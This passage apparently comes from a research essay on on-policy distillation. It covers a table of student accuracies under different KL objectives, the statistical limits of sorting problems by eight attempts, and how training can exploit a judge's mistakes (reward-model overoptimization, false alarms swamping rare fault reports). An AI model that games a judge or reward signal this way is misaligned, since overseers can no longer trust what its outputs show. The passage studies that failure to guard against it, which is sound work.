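The full method also trains only on selected tokens and tries to keep the student's answers varied. With a teacher that GRPO had improved, the students' average accuracy on eight benchmarks was:

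| Student size (parameters) | Reverse KL on all problems | Forward KL on all problems | GRPO without a teacher | Sorted problems, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 27.0% | 26.6% | 26.0% | 28.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 39.0% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 40.5% |
| 4 billion | 52.3% | 52.8% | 51.6% | 54.3% |

The gains are modest, and most runs used a single random seed. In a more direct comparison, students were trained on the same selected problems with either forward or reverse KL alone. Of the test problems that the teacher had solved but the student never had, students trained with forward KL solved 46–62%, depending on the student's size, and those trained with reverse KL solved 40–59%. Among problems that the student had sometimes solved, reverse KL made performance worse on fewer.

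Eight attempts are too few to show that a student can't solve a problem. A student that fails all eight could have a true success rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. A student with a 20% success rate will fail all eight attempts 17% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that zero observed successes don't imply zero ability, and they don't re-sort the problems as the student improves.

The sorting could do harm for rare behaviours. If the teacher reports once in 1,000 tasks and the student never does, both will almost always score zero in eight attempts, so the method would skip the task because their scores are the same. It is better suited to planted faults that the teacher reports a fifth of the time, although even then the teacher would score zero on one task in six.

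### The objection that training exploits the judge

Any method that rewards what a judge accepts also rewards the judge's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured this effect. As a policy was optimised against a learned reward model, the policy's quality according to a separate reference model first rose and then fell. The loops that Yu and colleagues found are a similar failure, with the teacher's probabilities as the judge.

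The risk is greater for rare behaviours because most of a judge's alarms can be false from the start. Suppose a student reports once in 1,000 tasks, and the earlier judge accepts 99% of reports and 1% of other replies. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model makes accepted reports and false alarms more likely by the same factor. If that factor is 1,000 before rescaling, the student ends up producing 8% reports, 83% false alarms and 8% replies the judge rejects. The judge would accept more than 90% of this output.

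A stronger teacher isn't necessarily better at distinguishing a student's right answers from its wrong ones. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, measured how often on-policy distillation would assign a lower loss to a student's wrong answer than to its right answer to the same question. With Gemma models, this happened for 22–27% of mathematics questions. With a small Qwen3 student on graduate-level questions, it happened 60% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 66% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The loss adds up over all tokens and also depends on the student's probabilities, so answer length may explain part of this.

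The objection is strongest when the judge's score is the training target and nobody checks the results. A developer can instead use the judge only to find candidates. A person reads only the replies that the judge accepts and adds the real reports to the training data as demonstrations. For duplicated columns, a short program could check whether the sheet contains the fault named in the report.

If the developer trains against the judge, they can use a second judge, kept out of training, to decide when to stop, provided it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. If the student reports only once in a billion tasks, its attempts would contain almost no reports for even a perfect judge to accept, so the developer would have to start with the teacher's demonstrations.
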